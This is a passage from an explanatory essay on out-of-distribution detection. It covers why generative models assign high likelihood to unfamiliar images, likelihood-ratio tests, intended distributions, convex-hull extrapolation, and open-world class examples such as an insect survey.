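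But the choice of coordinates cannot be the whole explanation. Le Lan and Dinh analyse continuous inputs, whereas there are only finitely many possible digital images, and models such as PixelCNN can assign each one a probability rather than a density. Re-encoding the images leaves those probabilities unchanged, yet PixelCNN also assigned higher probabilities to the house numbers.

Even when a model assigns actual probabilities rather than densities, the most probable outcome may not be a typical one. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 1,000 flips is all heads. It is about 10⁷⁰ times as probable as any particular sequence with 600 heads, but nobody will ever see it. Probabilities also depend on how finely the outcomes are divided. Li and colleagues imagine a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common,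 a model of the breeds gives a typical dog breed about a hundredth of the probability of a typical cat breed, which is irrelevant to anyone who wants to detect other species.

### Estimation error

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, think the high density that models assign to house numbers is an estimation error. A house number could be an atypical, high-density draw from the CIFAR-10 distribution only if that distribution could produce one, and they would not expect one to appear even in an infinite sample. The true density of house numbers under that distribution would then be zero.

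They support this by working out what would follow if the two supports overlapped. No test could separate the two sets perfectly, because some images could have come from either. A wrong density model could also detect anomalies better than the right one. Li and colleagues give an example in which normal readings follow N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, OOD readings follow N(2, 1), and the model is N(μ, 1). The correct model, with μ = 0, has an AUROC of 0.855. Moving μ to −5, where there are almost no readings of either kind, raises AUROC to 0.921, the highest possible here. The misplaced model gives lower density to higher readings, which is the best ranking when OOD readings tend to be higher than normal ones.

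Zhang and colleagues treat this possibility as a reason to doubt that the supports overlap. Li and colleagues conclude instead that estimating the density of normal data is the wrong goal. They found a similar conflict in the features that a trained image classifier computes. As they deliberately made a density model fit those features worse, the model got steadily better at detecting new classes.

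A very small error would be enough to explain the figures for Glow. Suppose a model spreads all but a billionth of its probability evenly over a region of ordinary photographs, and the remaining billionth evenly over a region of house numbers. It would produce a house number only once in a billion samples, and its likelihood on ordinary photographs would barely fall. To match the gap of 3,300 bits, the second region would need about 2³³³² times less volume than the first, which in 3,072 dimensions means being only about 2.1 times narrower in each direction. Zhang and colleagues likewise show that a model can generate good images and have a good likelihood on new data but still fail to detect out-of-distribution inputs.

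Training gives little protection against such errors. It raises the density of the training images, and it affects the density elsewhere only because the total probability must equal one. *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) makes the related point that many different density models are plausible given the same training data, and ordinary training selects just one of them. Anyone who distrusts a classifier's output on an OOD input has as much reason to distrust a density from a similar network. This would also explain why disagreement between models was useful to Choi and colleagues.

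The architecture affects which unfamiliar images get a high density. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that flows learn correlations between neighbouring pixels and ways of transforming images that are not specific to the training set. House numbers have large smooth areas, so a model that mainly predicts each pixel from its neighbours can easily predict their pixels, whatever the images depict. Li and colleagues believe the same weakness explains why the diffusion model failed on textures.

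A model can give unfamiliar images a high density yet never generate any. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and the Likelihood Paradox*, argue that this happens because these images lie in regions with almost no volume, close to surfaces with far fewer dimensions than the input space. In the calculation above, the house-number region could be as wide as the other region in most directions and a hundred times thinner in about 500 of them.

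Kamkari and colleagues estimate the local intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of directions in which one can move from an image without leaving the surface it lies on. A high density and a low dimension together suggest a region that holds little probability, so their detector uses both numbers. They see this as complementing the work on architectures, which explains why the density is high.

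### What a perfect density model would do

If Zhang and colleagues are right that the supports do not overlap, a perfect model would give every house number a density of zero, and a density threshold would separate the two sets without error. Changing the coordinates would make no difference, because zero divided by any determinant is still zero. Le Lan and Dinh conclude that even perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection, but they assume that the true density is positive everywhere in the input space, so the two results are compatible.

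The typical-set explanation also requires overlap. If it is correct, even a perfect model would give house numbers a high density, and only a test that rejects inputs with unusually high density could catch them. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) defend a version of this view in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*. They designed a test around the difference between the typical set and the region of highest density, and because it worked well, they argue that a failed likelihood test need not mean that the model is badly calibrated. The success of Choi and colleagues' score is a problem for that argument, since it shows that a detector can work on these images without recognising the typical set.

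Nalisnick and colleagues derived the variance argument for constant-volume flows, which may be unable to represent the true distribution of CIFAR-10, so the argument does not apply to every perfect model. Kamkari and colleagues' explanation concerns the densities that models actually learn, so it is compatible with estimation error.

For the image sets, the evidence seems to favour estimation error, but a finite sample cannot show that a density is exactly zero. CIFAR-10 contains trucks, for example, and a close photograph of a truck's side might show little except a number. The reply to Le Lan and Dinh also holds only where the supports are separate, which they clearly are not for many practical anomalies. A healthy sensor will often report 1.5, and so will one with a fault that adds 2 to every reading. Even a perfect density for healthy readings does not determine how suspicious that reading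 is.

### No score detects every kind of anomaly

Zhang and colleagues prove a more general result, which holds even if the detector uses the true distribution of normal inputs and so has no estimation error. For any detector that gives each input a single score, and can give different inputs the same score, there is some other distribution that the detector cannot distinguish from the normal one. At every threshold, it flags anomalies from that distribution exactly as often as it flags normal inputs, so its AUROC is 0.5.

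The distribution of density scores can stay the same even when the inputs that receive each score change. For example, a detector might score a sensor's readings by their density under the standard normal distribution, which gives −1.3 and 1.3 equal scores. If a fault makes the sensor drop every minus sign, half of the readings change, but the distribution of scores does not. A threshold that flags 5% of healthy readings will also flag 5% of the faulty ones. Counting the minus signs in a batch of readings would reveal this fault, but it would miss others.

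The theorem rules out a guarantee against all outside distributions, though house numbers may still be detectable. Any claim that a detector beats chance therefore needs an assumption about which anomalies matter. Conformal p-values avoid the theorem's limit because they guarantee only the false-alarm rate.

### Comparing two densities

Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, deny that the original finding was paradoxical. They give an example with normal data from N(0, 1) and outside data from N(0, ε²), where ε is small. The outside readings cluster around 0, so their average log density under the normal distribution is higher by (1 − ε²)/2. This follows from basic probability, and no neural network is involved. Zhang and Wischik accept low density as a sign that an input is an outlier, a rare draw from the normal distribution. To decide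 whether an input came from a different distribution, they argue, one must compare two densities:

R(x) = p_out(x) / p_in(x)

With normal data from N(0, 1) and outside data from N(2, 1), this likelihood ratio is exp(2x − 2).

| Reading x | Density under N(0, 1) | Density under N(2, 1) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.0044 | 0.0000015 | 0.00034 |
| 1.5 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 2.7 |

A density threshold flags a reading of −3 and accepts one of 1.5, but the ratio reverses that judgement. A reading of −3 is rare among normal data, but the outside distribution almost never produces it, so it is almost certainly normal. A reading of 1.5 is common among normal data but more common among outside data. The rare European sign from the traffic-sign example is like the reading of −3 if the only outside inputs to worry about are Chinese signs and kitchens.

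By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a threshold on the likelihood ratio misses the fewest outside inputs of all tests with the same false-alarm rate. The ratio therefore gives the highest possible AUROC for any given pair of distributions. In the earlier comparison of sensor regions, accepting all readings below 1.645 beat the density threshold because it was the likelihood-ratio test for a fault that adds 2.

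The ratio also satisfies Le Lan and Dinh's principle, because a change of coordinates divides both densities by the same determinant, which cancels. Using a ratio, the inspector would make the same decision about a pipe whether they recorded its radius, cross-section or flow.

How often outside inputs arrive still matters. If a share α of all inputs comes from outside, the probability that a given input does is

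P(outside | x) = αR(x) / (αR(x) + 1 − α)

At x = 1.5, the probability that the input is foreign is 73% if half of all inputs are foreign, but 2.7% if one in a hundred is. At that lower share, a reading must exceed about 3.3 to be more likely foreign than normal. The share of foreign inputs changes the sensible threshold but not the ranking of the inputs, so AUROC stays the same.

### Where the second distribution comes from

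Developers rarely know the distribution of anomalies, so they have to use a stand-in. The simplest, which Zhang and Wischik attribute to Bishop, is a constant density. The ratio then depends only on p_in, and the test becomes a density threshold, which is why that threshold works best against anomalies that spread evenly over the input space. In pixel coordinates, such anomalies look like static, so the threshold suits detecting a broken camera that produces random pixels, but there is no reason to expect it to work for images of house numbers. The choice of coordinates also matters, because a density that is constant in one set of coordinates is generally not constant in another.

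Complex images usually get low likelihoods, so one alternative adds L(x), the compressed image's size in bits, to log₂ p_in(x). This amounts to a likelihood ratio with an outside density proportional to 2^(−L(x)), which is high for simple images.

For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, a flat-coloured image has a log₂ density of about −1,800 and a typical CIFAR-10 image about −10,600, so the flat image looks more normal. If the flat image compressed to 800 bits and the CIFAR-10 image to 15,000 (invented sizes), adding these sizes to the log densities would give scores of about −1,000 and 4,400, and the flat image would look less normal.

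Other stand-ins need a second model. Developers can train it on copies of the training images, corrupted so that the background survives but the objects do not. The ratio then mostly cancels the background's contribution. They can also restrict the second model to small patches of the training images, which cancels the local pixel patterns that Kirichenko and colleagues identified. A third option is to use a large collection of other photographs, such as 80 Million Tiny Images. Developers can fit a density to these photographs, or estimate the ratio directly by training a classifier to separate the photographs from the normal data. Zhang and Wischik report that real photographs worked better than altered training images, and suspect this is because the photographs overlap more with the sets on which researchers test detectors. If so, some of the improvement may not carry over to other anomalies.

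A ratio built for the wrong anomalies can miss nearly all of the real ones. The test that flags readings above 1.645 catches only about one in 7,500 readings from a fault that subtracts 2, even though it flags one in twenty healthy readings. The density threshold catches 52% of the faulty readings. Zhang and colleagues accept that likelihood ratios are optimal for a correctly specified outside distribution, but they conclude that comparing ratios is useful only once researchers agree on which outside distributions matter. Zhang and Wischik acknowledge that how well a stand-in works for anomalies it does not resemble remains an open question.

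Choi and colleagues consider a method severely flawed if it needs to know the distribution of anomalies in advance, especially when anomalies are rare or an adversary chooses them. A credit card fraudster, for example, has no reason to repeat the patterns in last year's data. The researchers trained a detector only on normal card transactions, and it performed competitively with classifiers that learn from examples of fraud.

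## Inputs from parts of the problem space that the training data missed

A detector that learns what is normal from a sample can flag valid inputs as anomalies because the sample lacked inputs like them. If camera cars collected a traffic-sign classifier's training images only in summer, the detector may rate a stop sign in snow as almost as anomalous as a photo of a kitchen, even though the classifier has a label for stop signs.

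### How gaps arise

Some situations are rare, like the European sign that appears in one of every 100,000 images. Hodge and colleagues point out that others are too expensive or dangerous to collect data on. For example, few developers would stage near-collisions on a motorway to get training images.

Conditions can also change after the developers have finished collecting data. Rain or fog can be heavier than they expected, a worn camera mounting can make the picture shake, and a closed bridge can send an autonomous car through a tunnel. A hospital robot that used to deal with staff may start to deal with patients. Some sensor faults put an input outside the problem space. A slightly shaky picture of a stop sign still shows a stop sign, but a picture can be so blurred that no label is correct.

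Biased sampling is harder to notice. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) lists many ways it can affect image datasets. The top results of an internet search are easy to collect but may not be typical. People pose when they know they are being photographed, and volunteers who take pictures for a dataset may live in different places from the people who use the model.

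Most creators of image datasets choose a list of classes, often decide how many images each class should have, and then collect images until they have enough. This method, which survey statisticians call quota sampling, controls only the classes. A thousand photographs of each of forty traffic signs would balance the labels, but the weather, the dirt on the signs and the camera angle would still depend on where the photographs came from. Goldman and Tsotsos cite the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who found that a non-random sample of Italian towns gave poor results for the variables its designers had not controlled. Adding more quotas soon becomes impractical. With twenty yes-or-no conditions, such as snow or no snow, forty signs would need about 42 million separate quotas.

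Goldman and Tsotsos also ask whether a billion images are enough to represent a population of 10²⁰. That depends less on the fraction sampled than on how the images are chosen. A random sample of 10,000 images estimates a classifier's accuracy to within about one percentage point, however large the population is, but nobody can draw images at random from everything a camera might see. Goldman and Tsotsos give one case that comes close, in which a hospital could collect every X-ray it takes in a year. If its X-rays change little from year to year, these would serve as a random sample, but only for that hospital.

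### Never sampled or sampled too thinly

More data will fill some gaps but not others. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, a study of additive models for tabular data, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) explain the difference using two domains. The population domain Ω₀ contains the inputs for which the model should work. The sampled domain Ω_s is the part of Ω₀ that the sample covers, and it is always smaller than Ω₀ when the sample is finite.

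If the way people collect data excludes part of Ω₀, then Ω_s grows only towards a smaller region, Ω₁, as the sample grows, and the rest of Ω₀ never gets any examples. If the collection can reach all of Ω₀ but favours some inputs, Ω_s does approach Ω₀, but some regions may still have far fewer examples than they should. Dimitriadis and colleagues note that good predictions can be especially valuable in these regions.

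The rare European sign is in a part of the problem space that the camera cars sampled too little. The sign has a 61% chance of being absent from 50,000 images, but less than a 1% chance of being absent from 500,000. The cars never sampled the part with snow, and ten times as many summer drives would still contain none.

Developers can partly correct for thin sampling by giving more weight in training to the few examples they have. They can't do this when the data contains no examples of a condition, such as snow. The versions of conformal p-values that handle covariate shift have the same limit, since they also reweight existing data.

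A developer may not be able to tell from the sample alone which kind of gap it has. If 50,000 independent driving images contain no snow, the developer can be 95% confident that the collection process produces snow in fewer than about 6 of every 100,000 images. The process may therefore produce snow rarely or never. The developer has to check the driving records to find out that the cars never drove in winter.

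### The intended distribution

Kaur, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Using Semantic Information for Defining and Detecting OOD Inputs*, propose to stop treating these gaps as anomalies. Their reference is the intended distribution, D_I, which covers the images that the classifier is likely to meet in the real world. They assume that

supp(D) ⊂ supp(D_I) ⊂ 𝒳

where D is the training distribution, supp means support, and 𝒳 is the input space. The intended set contains every image x for which D_I(x) > ε, where ε is a small positive number. To judge a new image, they consider only its semantically relevant part, rel(x), which is the part that determines the label. The image is OOD if that part has a low probability under D_I.

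In one example, a classifier sorts photographs into "sitting birds" and "flying birds". The training photographs show sitting birds on trees and flying birds in the sky, but users will also photograph birds on snow or water.

| Image | Relative to the training distribution | Relative to the intended distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Bird on a tree | normal | normal |
| Bird on snow | OOD | normal |
| Tree without a bird | OOD, but easy to miss | OOD |
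| Dog | OOD | OOD |

The bird on snow is an unrepresented input. Its relevant part, a sitting bird, is common in the training photographs, and only the background is new. The tree without a bird, by contrast, has a familiar background but contains nothing that either label could apply to. A detector that responds mainly to backgrounds would get both images wrong.

This definition depends on a decision about what the classifier is for, because the training data cannot show whether it should handle birds on snow. The assumption that the training distribution lies inside the intended one can also be wrong. About a third of the synthetic runway images, for example, lay outside the operational design domain.

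Estimating D_I is difficult because the developer has no sample from it. Kaur and colleagues try to get around this by extracting the relevant part of each training image. They make two assumptions:

1. Some function F can extract the relevant part of any image without changing its correct label.
2. The extracted parts of the training images follow a distribution D′ that differs from D_I by at most δ.

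They then prove that, as the training set grows, the estimate ends up within δ of the intended distribution.

The second assumption matters most. It is plausible if the training set lacks only certain backgrounds, because removing the tree from one picture and the snow from another leaves two similar birds. It is much less plausible if the relevant parts are missing. For example, isolating the birds in a training set without penguins still gives the model no penguins to learn from. The same is true of the rare European sign, because changing the backgrounds of other signs doesn't produce its shape.

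The guarantee may also be weaker than it looks. Kaur and colleagues define the difference between D′ and D_I as the largest value of |D′(x) − D_I(x)| for any x. If D′(x) is the probability of a single image, two distributions can be very close by this measure without sharing any images. Suppose one spreads its probability evenly over a million images and the other over a million different ones. The largest difference is then only one in a million, so δ could be tiny even if the training data missed the entire intended set.

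### A detector that ignores the background

Their main detector uses a segmentation network, which labels each pixel of an image instead of the image as a whole. It works as follows:

1. Train the network to label each pixel with one of the classes or as background.
2. Given a new image, keep the pixels for which a class is the most likely label.
3. Average the softmax shares of those labels over the pixels kept.
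4. Flag the image if the average is below a threshold.

If a bird occupies three pixels with shares of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the score is their average, 0.8. The other pixels are not included, so whether they show a tree or snow does not directly affect the score. They can still affect it indirectly, because the network uses a pixel's surroundings to choose its label.

The score also doesn't depend on how many pixels the network keeps. If the network wrongly labels a single leaf pixel as "bird" with a share of 0.95, a picture of an empty tree scores 0.95. If it keeps no pixels, the average is undefined, and the developer needs a separate rule to flag the image. The training images also need a label for every pixel, which takes far more work than one label per image.

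### Shared backgrounds and missed anomalies

Kaur and colleagues compared this detector with five older ones that use a trained classifier's outputs or internal features. In one test, called Birds, the classes were waterbirds and landbirds, and the OOD images showed water or land without birds. In the other, which used CelebA faces, the classes were grey hair and other hair, and the OOD images showed bald men. In both tests, the OOD images shared features with the training images but lacked the bird or hair that the classifier was supposed to judge.

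The table gives the percentage of OOD images that each detector flagged, which is 100% minus FPR@95. Higher is better, and a detector that scored images at random would flag 5%.

| Detector | Birds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax share | 25.3% | 16.3% |
| ODIN | 22.8% | 18.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 30.7% | 21.3% |
| Energy | 25.8% | 28.7% |
| Gram | 41.8% | 18.8% |
| Segmentation (Kaur and colleagues) | 99.0% | 74.4% |

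A detector can miss an out-of-distribution image that shares a background with the training images, because the classifier may have learned to use that background as evidence. If most waterbirds in the training set appear on water, the classifier may confidently label a photo of an empty lake "waterbird". A detector that treats high confidence as a sign of normality would then accept the photo.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Kaur and colleagues took the figures for the five older detectors from a 2022 study by Ming and colleagues instead of rerunning the detectors. The new detector also had a large advantage, because it used networks trained to find birds and to separate hair from the rest of a face. On Birds, the anomalies were images without birds, so the segmentation network had learned almost exactly the task the test required. The results support the idea that background matters,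 but they do not show how well the detector would work when nobody can label the relevant pixels.

### False alarms on valid inputs

Kaur and colleagues tested whether detectors would accept inputs that were not represented in the training data. They trained a classifier on nine classes, including cups, bananas, zebras and kites, from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. They then tested it on pictures of the same classes from VizWiz, a collection of photographs taken by visually impaired people. The classifier was still right on 68% of the VizWiz pictures without quality problems, compared with 74% of new COCO images.

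Since these clear pictures counted as normal, the ideal AUROC was 0.5, or chance. The older detectors all scored above 0.5, while the segmentation detector scored below it. Kaur and colleagues conclude that their detector cannot tell the two sets apart, but a score below 0.5 means that it tended to rank the VizWiz pictures as more normal than the COCO images.

They also tested VizWiz pictures that were blurred, obstructed, too bright or too dark, which they counted as OOD because nobody could label them. The segmentation detector reached an AUROC of 0.985 with its better score. On COCO images of other classes, such as traffic lights and fire hydrants, they report an AUROC at least 28.86% higher than that of any older detector they tried. These images came from the same collection as the training images, so the detectors could not rely on a change in photographic style.

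The MNIST experiment used two versions of the handwritten digits. About 97% of the training images had digits blended into patches of colour photographs, and about 3% had coloured digits on coloured backgrounds. The rare version is an example of an undersampled region, but the classifier was about as accurate on it (91%) as on the common one (90%). The older detectors still ranked the rare images as more anomalous. These false alarms would have led to discarding images that the classifier usually classified correctly.

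Here Kaur and colleagues used a different detector, based on a person's knowledge of the data. It divides an image into segments, removes those away from the centre and turns the rest black and white. It then compares the result with one reference image of each digit and flags the input if none is similar enough. On the rare version, it wrongly flagged 2.95% of images, the lowest rate in the comparison. The method assumes that digits appear in the centre and that one example can represent every way of writing a digit.

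Ignoring the background helped less when the anomalies did not share it. For the COCO classifier, the segmentation detector had an AUROC of 0.973 on house numbers, compared with 0.990 for the Mahalanobis detector. For the MNIST classifier, the expert-guided detector had an AUROC of 0.843 on pictures of clothing, compared with 0.860 for Mahalanobis.

All of these results date from 2023, and the older detectors date from 2016 to 2020, so the table does not show how well current detectors perform. Some later work addresses shared backgrounds by changing the training data. Hodge and colleagues (2025) describe a method called FodFoM, which finds the objects in training images and blurs them, leaving mostly background. A detector trained with these images as examples of OOD inputs can learn that a familiar background is not enough to make an input in-distribution. The method needs a model that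 can locate the objects, but it does not need a label for every pixel.

### Inputs between training points

A common way to think about gaps is that a model is safe when it interpolates between its training points and unsafe when it extrapolates beyond them. The usual formal version of this idea uses the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training points:

Hull(x₁, …, x_N) = {Σ aᵢxᵢ : aᵢ ≥ 0, Σ aᵢ = 1}

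In one dimension, the convex hull of the training data is the interval from the smallest training value to the largest. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the training points.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that in more than about 100 dimensions, almost no new input lies in the convex hull of the training data. They start from a theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the probability that a new point lies in the convex hull of N earlier points approaches 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d and 0 if it is below. This threshold is about 11 trillion points at d = 100 and about 10⁴⁵⁹ at d = 3,072, the number of values in a small colour image.

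A point lies outside the hull if it goes further than every training point in at least one direction. With 50,000 training points in one dimension, a new point drawn from the same distribution has only a 2 in 50,001 chance of falling outside their range. With 3,072 independent coordinates, the chance of exceeding the training range in at least one is already about 12%, and a point within range on every coordinate can still lie outside the hull in a direction between the axes. *On the expected number of facets for the convex hull of samples* (2024) extends the argument to other distributions. For distributions with heavy tails, guaranteeing that new points fall in the hull takes far more than c^d/d^(3/2) samples, which is again exponential in d.

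Real images probably lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space, but this does not necessarily make interpolation easier. Balestriero and colleagues tested points on a one-dimensional curve that bends through many dimensions, and the number of samples needed still grew exponentially. It stopped growing only when the data lay in a flat subspace with a fixed number of dimensions. On a circle, for example, a new point between two training points lies just outside the straight line that joins them, so it is outside the hull however many training points there are.

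They also tested whether interpolation is more common among the features that a neural network computes. They took a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, picked a few of its 512 features at random, and measured how many test images lay in the hull of the training images.

| Images | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

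Adding features can only lower these shares, because a point inside the full hull is also inside the hull of any selection of features.

Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, found that every test image in MNIST and CIFAR-10 lies outside the convex hull of its training set in pixel space. The CIFAR-10 test images also lay outside the hull when represented by 64 features taken near the end of a trained network. But the test images were fairly close to the hull, much closer than random points would have been. The furthest CIFAR-10 test image was about 3,500 units from the hull in pixel space, while the average distance between two training images was 4,838 and the hull's diameter was 13,621.

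Classifiers label most of these test images correctly, so being outside the hull is not a useful warning of error. Yousefzadeh distinguishes moderate extrapolation, which stays within the scope of the training set, from extrapolation beyond that scope, such as asking a classifier of shoes to find tumours in a scan. Distance from the hull may help to separate the two, but he warns that distances in pixel space are not always meaningful. For example, changing the background behind a cat moves the image a long way in pixel space without changing its label.

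An input inside the convex hull of the training data can still be unlike any training example. The average of two training photographs, one of a stop sign and one of a speed limit sign, lies in the hull, but it looks like a double exposure and has no correct label. If the training points are spread around a circle, the centre also lies in their hull, though it may be far from all of them.

Dimitriadis and colleagues tested gaps of this kind in tables of numbers, which have fewer dimensions. They removed a connected region from the interior of each dataset's convex hull, trained models on the rest and tested them on the removed data. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. On a dataset called treasury, the R² of LightGBM, a widely used model made of decision trees, fell from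 0.992 on ordinary test data to −0.275 in the gap. The R² of their additive model, which combines smooth curves, fell only from 0.995 to 0.904. They searched for regions that would be hard to predict, so an ordinary gap would probably reduce accuracy less.

Over 22 datasets, the additive model's R² fell on average by 0.247 less than LightGBM's when the models were tested in a gap in their training data. Dimitriadis and colleagues attribute this to the additive model's smoothness, but they had excluded datasets on which both models had a negative R² in the gap. On one of these, the additive model's R² fell from 0.985 on ordinary data to −111 in the gap, while LightGBM's fell only to −5.7. Smooth curves can therefore fill some gaps well and others very badly, and the additive model's accuracy on ordinary data did not reveal which would happen.

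### What it costs to accept or reject

Rejecting an input because the training data missed inputs like it can discard a correct answer. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) call this a loss of availability, meaning that the system is less often ready to give a correct answer. They illustrate it by brightening CIFAR-10 images in steps and measuring a classifier's accuracy on each version.

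| Brightness factor | Accuracy | Right answers lost per error avoided, if a detector rejects every image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 93.7% | 14.9 |
| 2 | 80.4% | 4.1 |
| 3 | 55.2% | 1.2 |
| 4 | 37.9% | 0.6 |

The table shows no obvious point where the distribution ends. A detector that rejects everything at factor 2 loses about four correct answers for each error it avoids, which may be acceptable in a medical system but not in a photo album. A detector that accepts these images lets through about three times as many errors as it would on the originals.

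The same trade-off applies to the clear VizWiz pictures. If Kaur and colleagues' classifier answers for all of them, about 32 of every 100 answers will be wrong, compared with 26 on COCO. Their definition counts these pictures as normal, which means only that the classifier ought to handle them. They could check whether it does only because someone had collected and labelled the pictures.

The developers have no such labels for a region they never sampled. Dimitriadis and colleagues point out that a model can then learn a rule that fits the sampled region almost perfectly but fails outside it. Suppose a model learns a car's braking distance from tests at speeds between 48 and 52 km/h. The true distance grows with the square of the speed, but a straight line matches it to within 0.2% over this narrow range. At 100 km/h, the same line predicts only three-quarters of the true distance. More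 tests between 48 and 52 km/h would hardly help, and the model would look reliable because it would be accurate on held-out data from that range.

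## Inputs that do not belong to the problem space

Developers can in principle fill a gap in the problem space by collecting and labelling the inputs they missed. That does not work for inputs with no correct label, such as the kitchen photograph given to the traffic-sign classifier. More photographs of stop signs might help a detector flag the kitchen photograph as anomalous, but none of the classifier's labels would be correct for it.

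Accuracy and loss are also undefined for such inputs, because both compare the classifier's answer with the correct one, and no traffic sign label is correct for the kitchen. Developers who want to include it in a test have to change what counts as correct, for example by giving credit for declining to answer, as they might when a chatbot gets a question outside its scope. The test then measures how well the system recognises inputs it should not answer, which is a different skill from naming traffic signs.

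*Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection* (2023) uses covariate shift to define one of its two kinds of OOD sample, and this definition has the same problem. It requires p(y|x) to stay the same, but if y has to be one of forty traffic signs, there is no correct p(y|x) for an image of a kitchen.

### A survey of freshwater insects

Dietterich's 2021 slides describe a project, BugID, in which this problem made a fairly accurate classifier unusable. BugID aimed to assess the health of streams from the insects and other small invertebrates that live in them. Field workers collected specimens with a net, photographed them in a laboratory and had a classifier identify them. The classifier covered 54 classes of interest to the US Environmental Protection Agency and was right about 90% of the time on specimens from those classes.

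However, the United States has about 1,200 species of freshwater insects, and the net also picked up small rocks, leaves and trash. A simple estimate from 2011 put the equal error rate for telling new classes from the 54 known ones at 20%. At the threshold where the two error rates are equal, the detector accepts 20% of specimens from new classes and rejects 20% of those from known classes.

Suppose a sample contains 700 specimens from the 54 classes and 300 from new classes. At that threshold, the detector accepts 560 of the first group and 60 of the second. The classifier will misname those 60, about 10% of the accepted specimens, even if it never confuses two of its 54 classes. If the proportions were reversed, 37% of the accepted specimens would come from new classes. Dietterich concludes that the classifier is not usable until someone solves the problem of new classes. He repeats the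 warning in his later slides, *AI in Open Worlds* (2024), and gives the number of freshwater insect species worldwide as about 76,000.

A new insect species and a pebble are both unknown to the classifier, but only the insect has a correct species name, or will have one once a specialist describes it. Its presence in the stream may also be useful evidence about the water. If the classifier gives the insect the name of a similar one, it records the wrong animal, though the name can be partly right, since an unlisted stonefly is still a stonefly. Calling the pebble a stonefly adds an animal that was never there. The new species is probably harder to detect as unknown, because it looks more like the insects the classifier knows.

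No list of labels could include species that are still unknown, and new species are likely to remain common. *Open-Insect* (Chen, Lang and colleagues, 2025), a set of images for testing whether models recognise insects of unfamiliar species, cites an estimate that some 90% of Earth's species are completely unknown.

### Adding a label for everything else

Developers can sometimes bring unwanted inputs into a problem space by giving a model a different task. *A machine learning pipeline for automated insect monitoring* (2024) describes a system for camera traps, which photograph the insects that land on a lit screen at night. One model first classifies each insect as a moth or not a moth, and a second model then identifies the species of each moth. *Insect Identification in the Wild* (2024) calls the first step a prerequisite for camera traps, because other insects appear too.

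The first model decides whether an image shows a moth, and the second names the moth's species. A beetle is outside the second model's problem space because that model can only name moths, but the first model has a correct answer for it, "not a moth". The developers trained the first model on 350,000 images of moths and 350,000 of other animals, and it correctly classified 95.10% of 1,000 insect images from the traps. The second model identified the correct species in 77.81% of a small set of trap images, compared with 86.14% of new images from the online collection that supplied its training data.

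The first model's examples of "not a moth" come from eleven groups of insects and arachnids, including flies, beetles, ants and spiders. If a dead leaf blew onto the screen, "not a moth" would be the right answer, but the training data would contain nothing like it. The leaf would be an unrepresented input for the first model and outside the problem space of the second.

This first step does not filter out unfamiliar moths. There are almost 160,000 known moth species, many with very few photographs, so the developers train a separate model for each region's list of species. A moth from outside the list should pass the first step because it is a moth, but the regional model has no correct name for it.

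### Whether a new class belongs to the problem space

Researchers agree that a pebble is outside the problem space of an insect classifier, but they disagree about an insect from an unlisted species. Yang and colleagues say that for most machine-learning tasks, "distribution" should refer to the distribution of labels, so an OOD input is one whose label is not among those in the training data, and the model should make no prediction for it. They make an exception for models not meant to transfer to new settings. Such a model, for example an AI trained to play one game, should refuse to act in any environment that differs from its training environment.

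Ahmed and Courville (2020), in *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, draw a similar boundary by asking what the model is for. In their example, a kitchen with a bed in the middle is an anomaly for a model that classifies scenes. A model that recognises objects should still recognise the bed, and being less sure of it because of the kitchen would be a form of bias. They argue that OOD detection is too broad to be meaningful until someone specifies the model's task. In object recognition, a new kind of object is an anomaly, and a photograph that may show a new species should be referred to an expert.

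They also discuss the liger, the offspring of a lion and a tigress, which does not fit neatly into a list of labels. If the training data contain lions and tigers, they think a model should give each of those labels a probability of 50% for a liger. Neither label is correct, but this answer is more informative to the user than a refusal.

The other view draws the boundary around the domain in which people intend to use the system, such as the operational design domain that Hodge and colleagues describe. Under both views, the Chinese sign is outside the problem space, because the classifier has no label for it and the car is not meant to drive in China. But suppose a European country introduces a new warning sign. The sign is not on the list, yet it stands on a road where the car is meant to drive, so the second view places it inside the problem space. The same is true of an unlisted mayfly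 in an American stream.

The first view correctly identifies the inputs on which every answer is wrong. It is easy to apply, because checking whether an input's true class is on the list requires no judgement about the developers' intentions. But it puts the mayfly and the pebble in the same category. The second view separates them and allows for the possibility that the list is incomplete, which the people running the survey would want to fix. But it requires a clear statement of what the system is for, and "freshwater samples" would be too loose, since those samples regularly contain pebbles.

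The disagreement is partly about whether the classifier's task (choosing one of 54 labels) or the survey's task (finding out which insects live in the stream) defines the problem space.

| Input | Does the classifier have a right label? | Does the survey's question have an answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Stonefly of a listed class, badly lit | yes | yes |
| Insect of an unlisted species | no | yes |
| Pebble, leaf or trash | no | no |

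The new species is therefore outside the classifier's problem space but inside the survey's, so developers should ignore the classifier's answer but keep the specimen.

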